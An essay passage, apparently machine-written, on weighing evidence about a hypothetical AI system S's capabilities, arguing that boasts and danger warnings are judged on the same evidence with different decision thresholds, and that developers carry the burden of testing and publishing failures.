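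Say both of them claim a success rate of 30%, and S fails eight valid attempts. This result is about 16 times as likely if the true rate is 1% as it is if the rate is 30%, so someone who started at even odds between the two rates should now give the claim about a 6% chance of being true. The hospital would be foolish to buy S on a 6% chance that it works, while the government may well be right to restrict S on a 6% chance that it is dangerous. One person could consistently give both pieces of advice, because the two decisions apply different thresholds to the same probability, and those thresholds depend on the consequences of being wrong.

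The consequences of a mistake can't change the 6%. Someone can consistently demand stronger proof of the boast than of the warning, but only if they judge both on the same evidence. A developer is inconsistent if it tells customers that 12 crashed runs don't count and then tells a regulator that S failed all 20. So is a critic who dismisses S's successes as memorised answers when the company advertises them, then cites the same successes as proof of danger. To prevent this, evaluators could label the runs and estimate the success rate before they learn whether the claim is a boast or a warning.

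Some apparent double standards are legitimate. The boast and the warning often differ in content, because a customer needs S to succeed most of the time, while an attacker may need only one success in a hundred attempts. High stakes can also justify collecting more evidence, such as spending a month on elicitation instead of an afternoon. This is consistent as long as the results of the longer elicitation are also used to evaluate the boast.

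The burden of proof determines what people do while the question is still open. When the claim is a warning, an undecided result should leave the safeguards in place, because a developer can easily make "we have not established that S is dangerous" sound like "S is safe". When the claim is promotional, an undecided result gives the customer no reason to pay. The developer has to do the testing in both cases, which seems fair because it has the model, the logs and the money, and it profits from the sale or the release.

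People who issue warnings have a smaller duty, which is to make a claim that could be refuted. They may have no access to S and can't be expected to run a hundred trials, but they can name the task, the effort an attacker would make and the success rate that worries them. Without those details, the developer can't refute the warning, however much testing it does.

Lakatos's leniency towards young programmes also concerns the burden rather than the evidence. He saw nothing dishonest in sticking with a programme that is doing badly, provided its record stays public. A laboratory that believes in S can therefore keep spending its own money on S after 20 valid failures, but it has to publish them.
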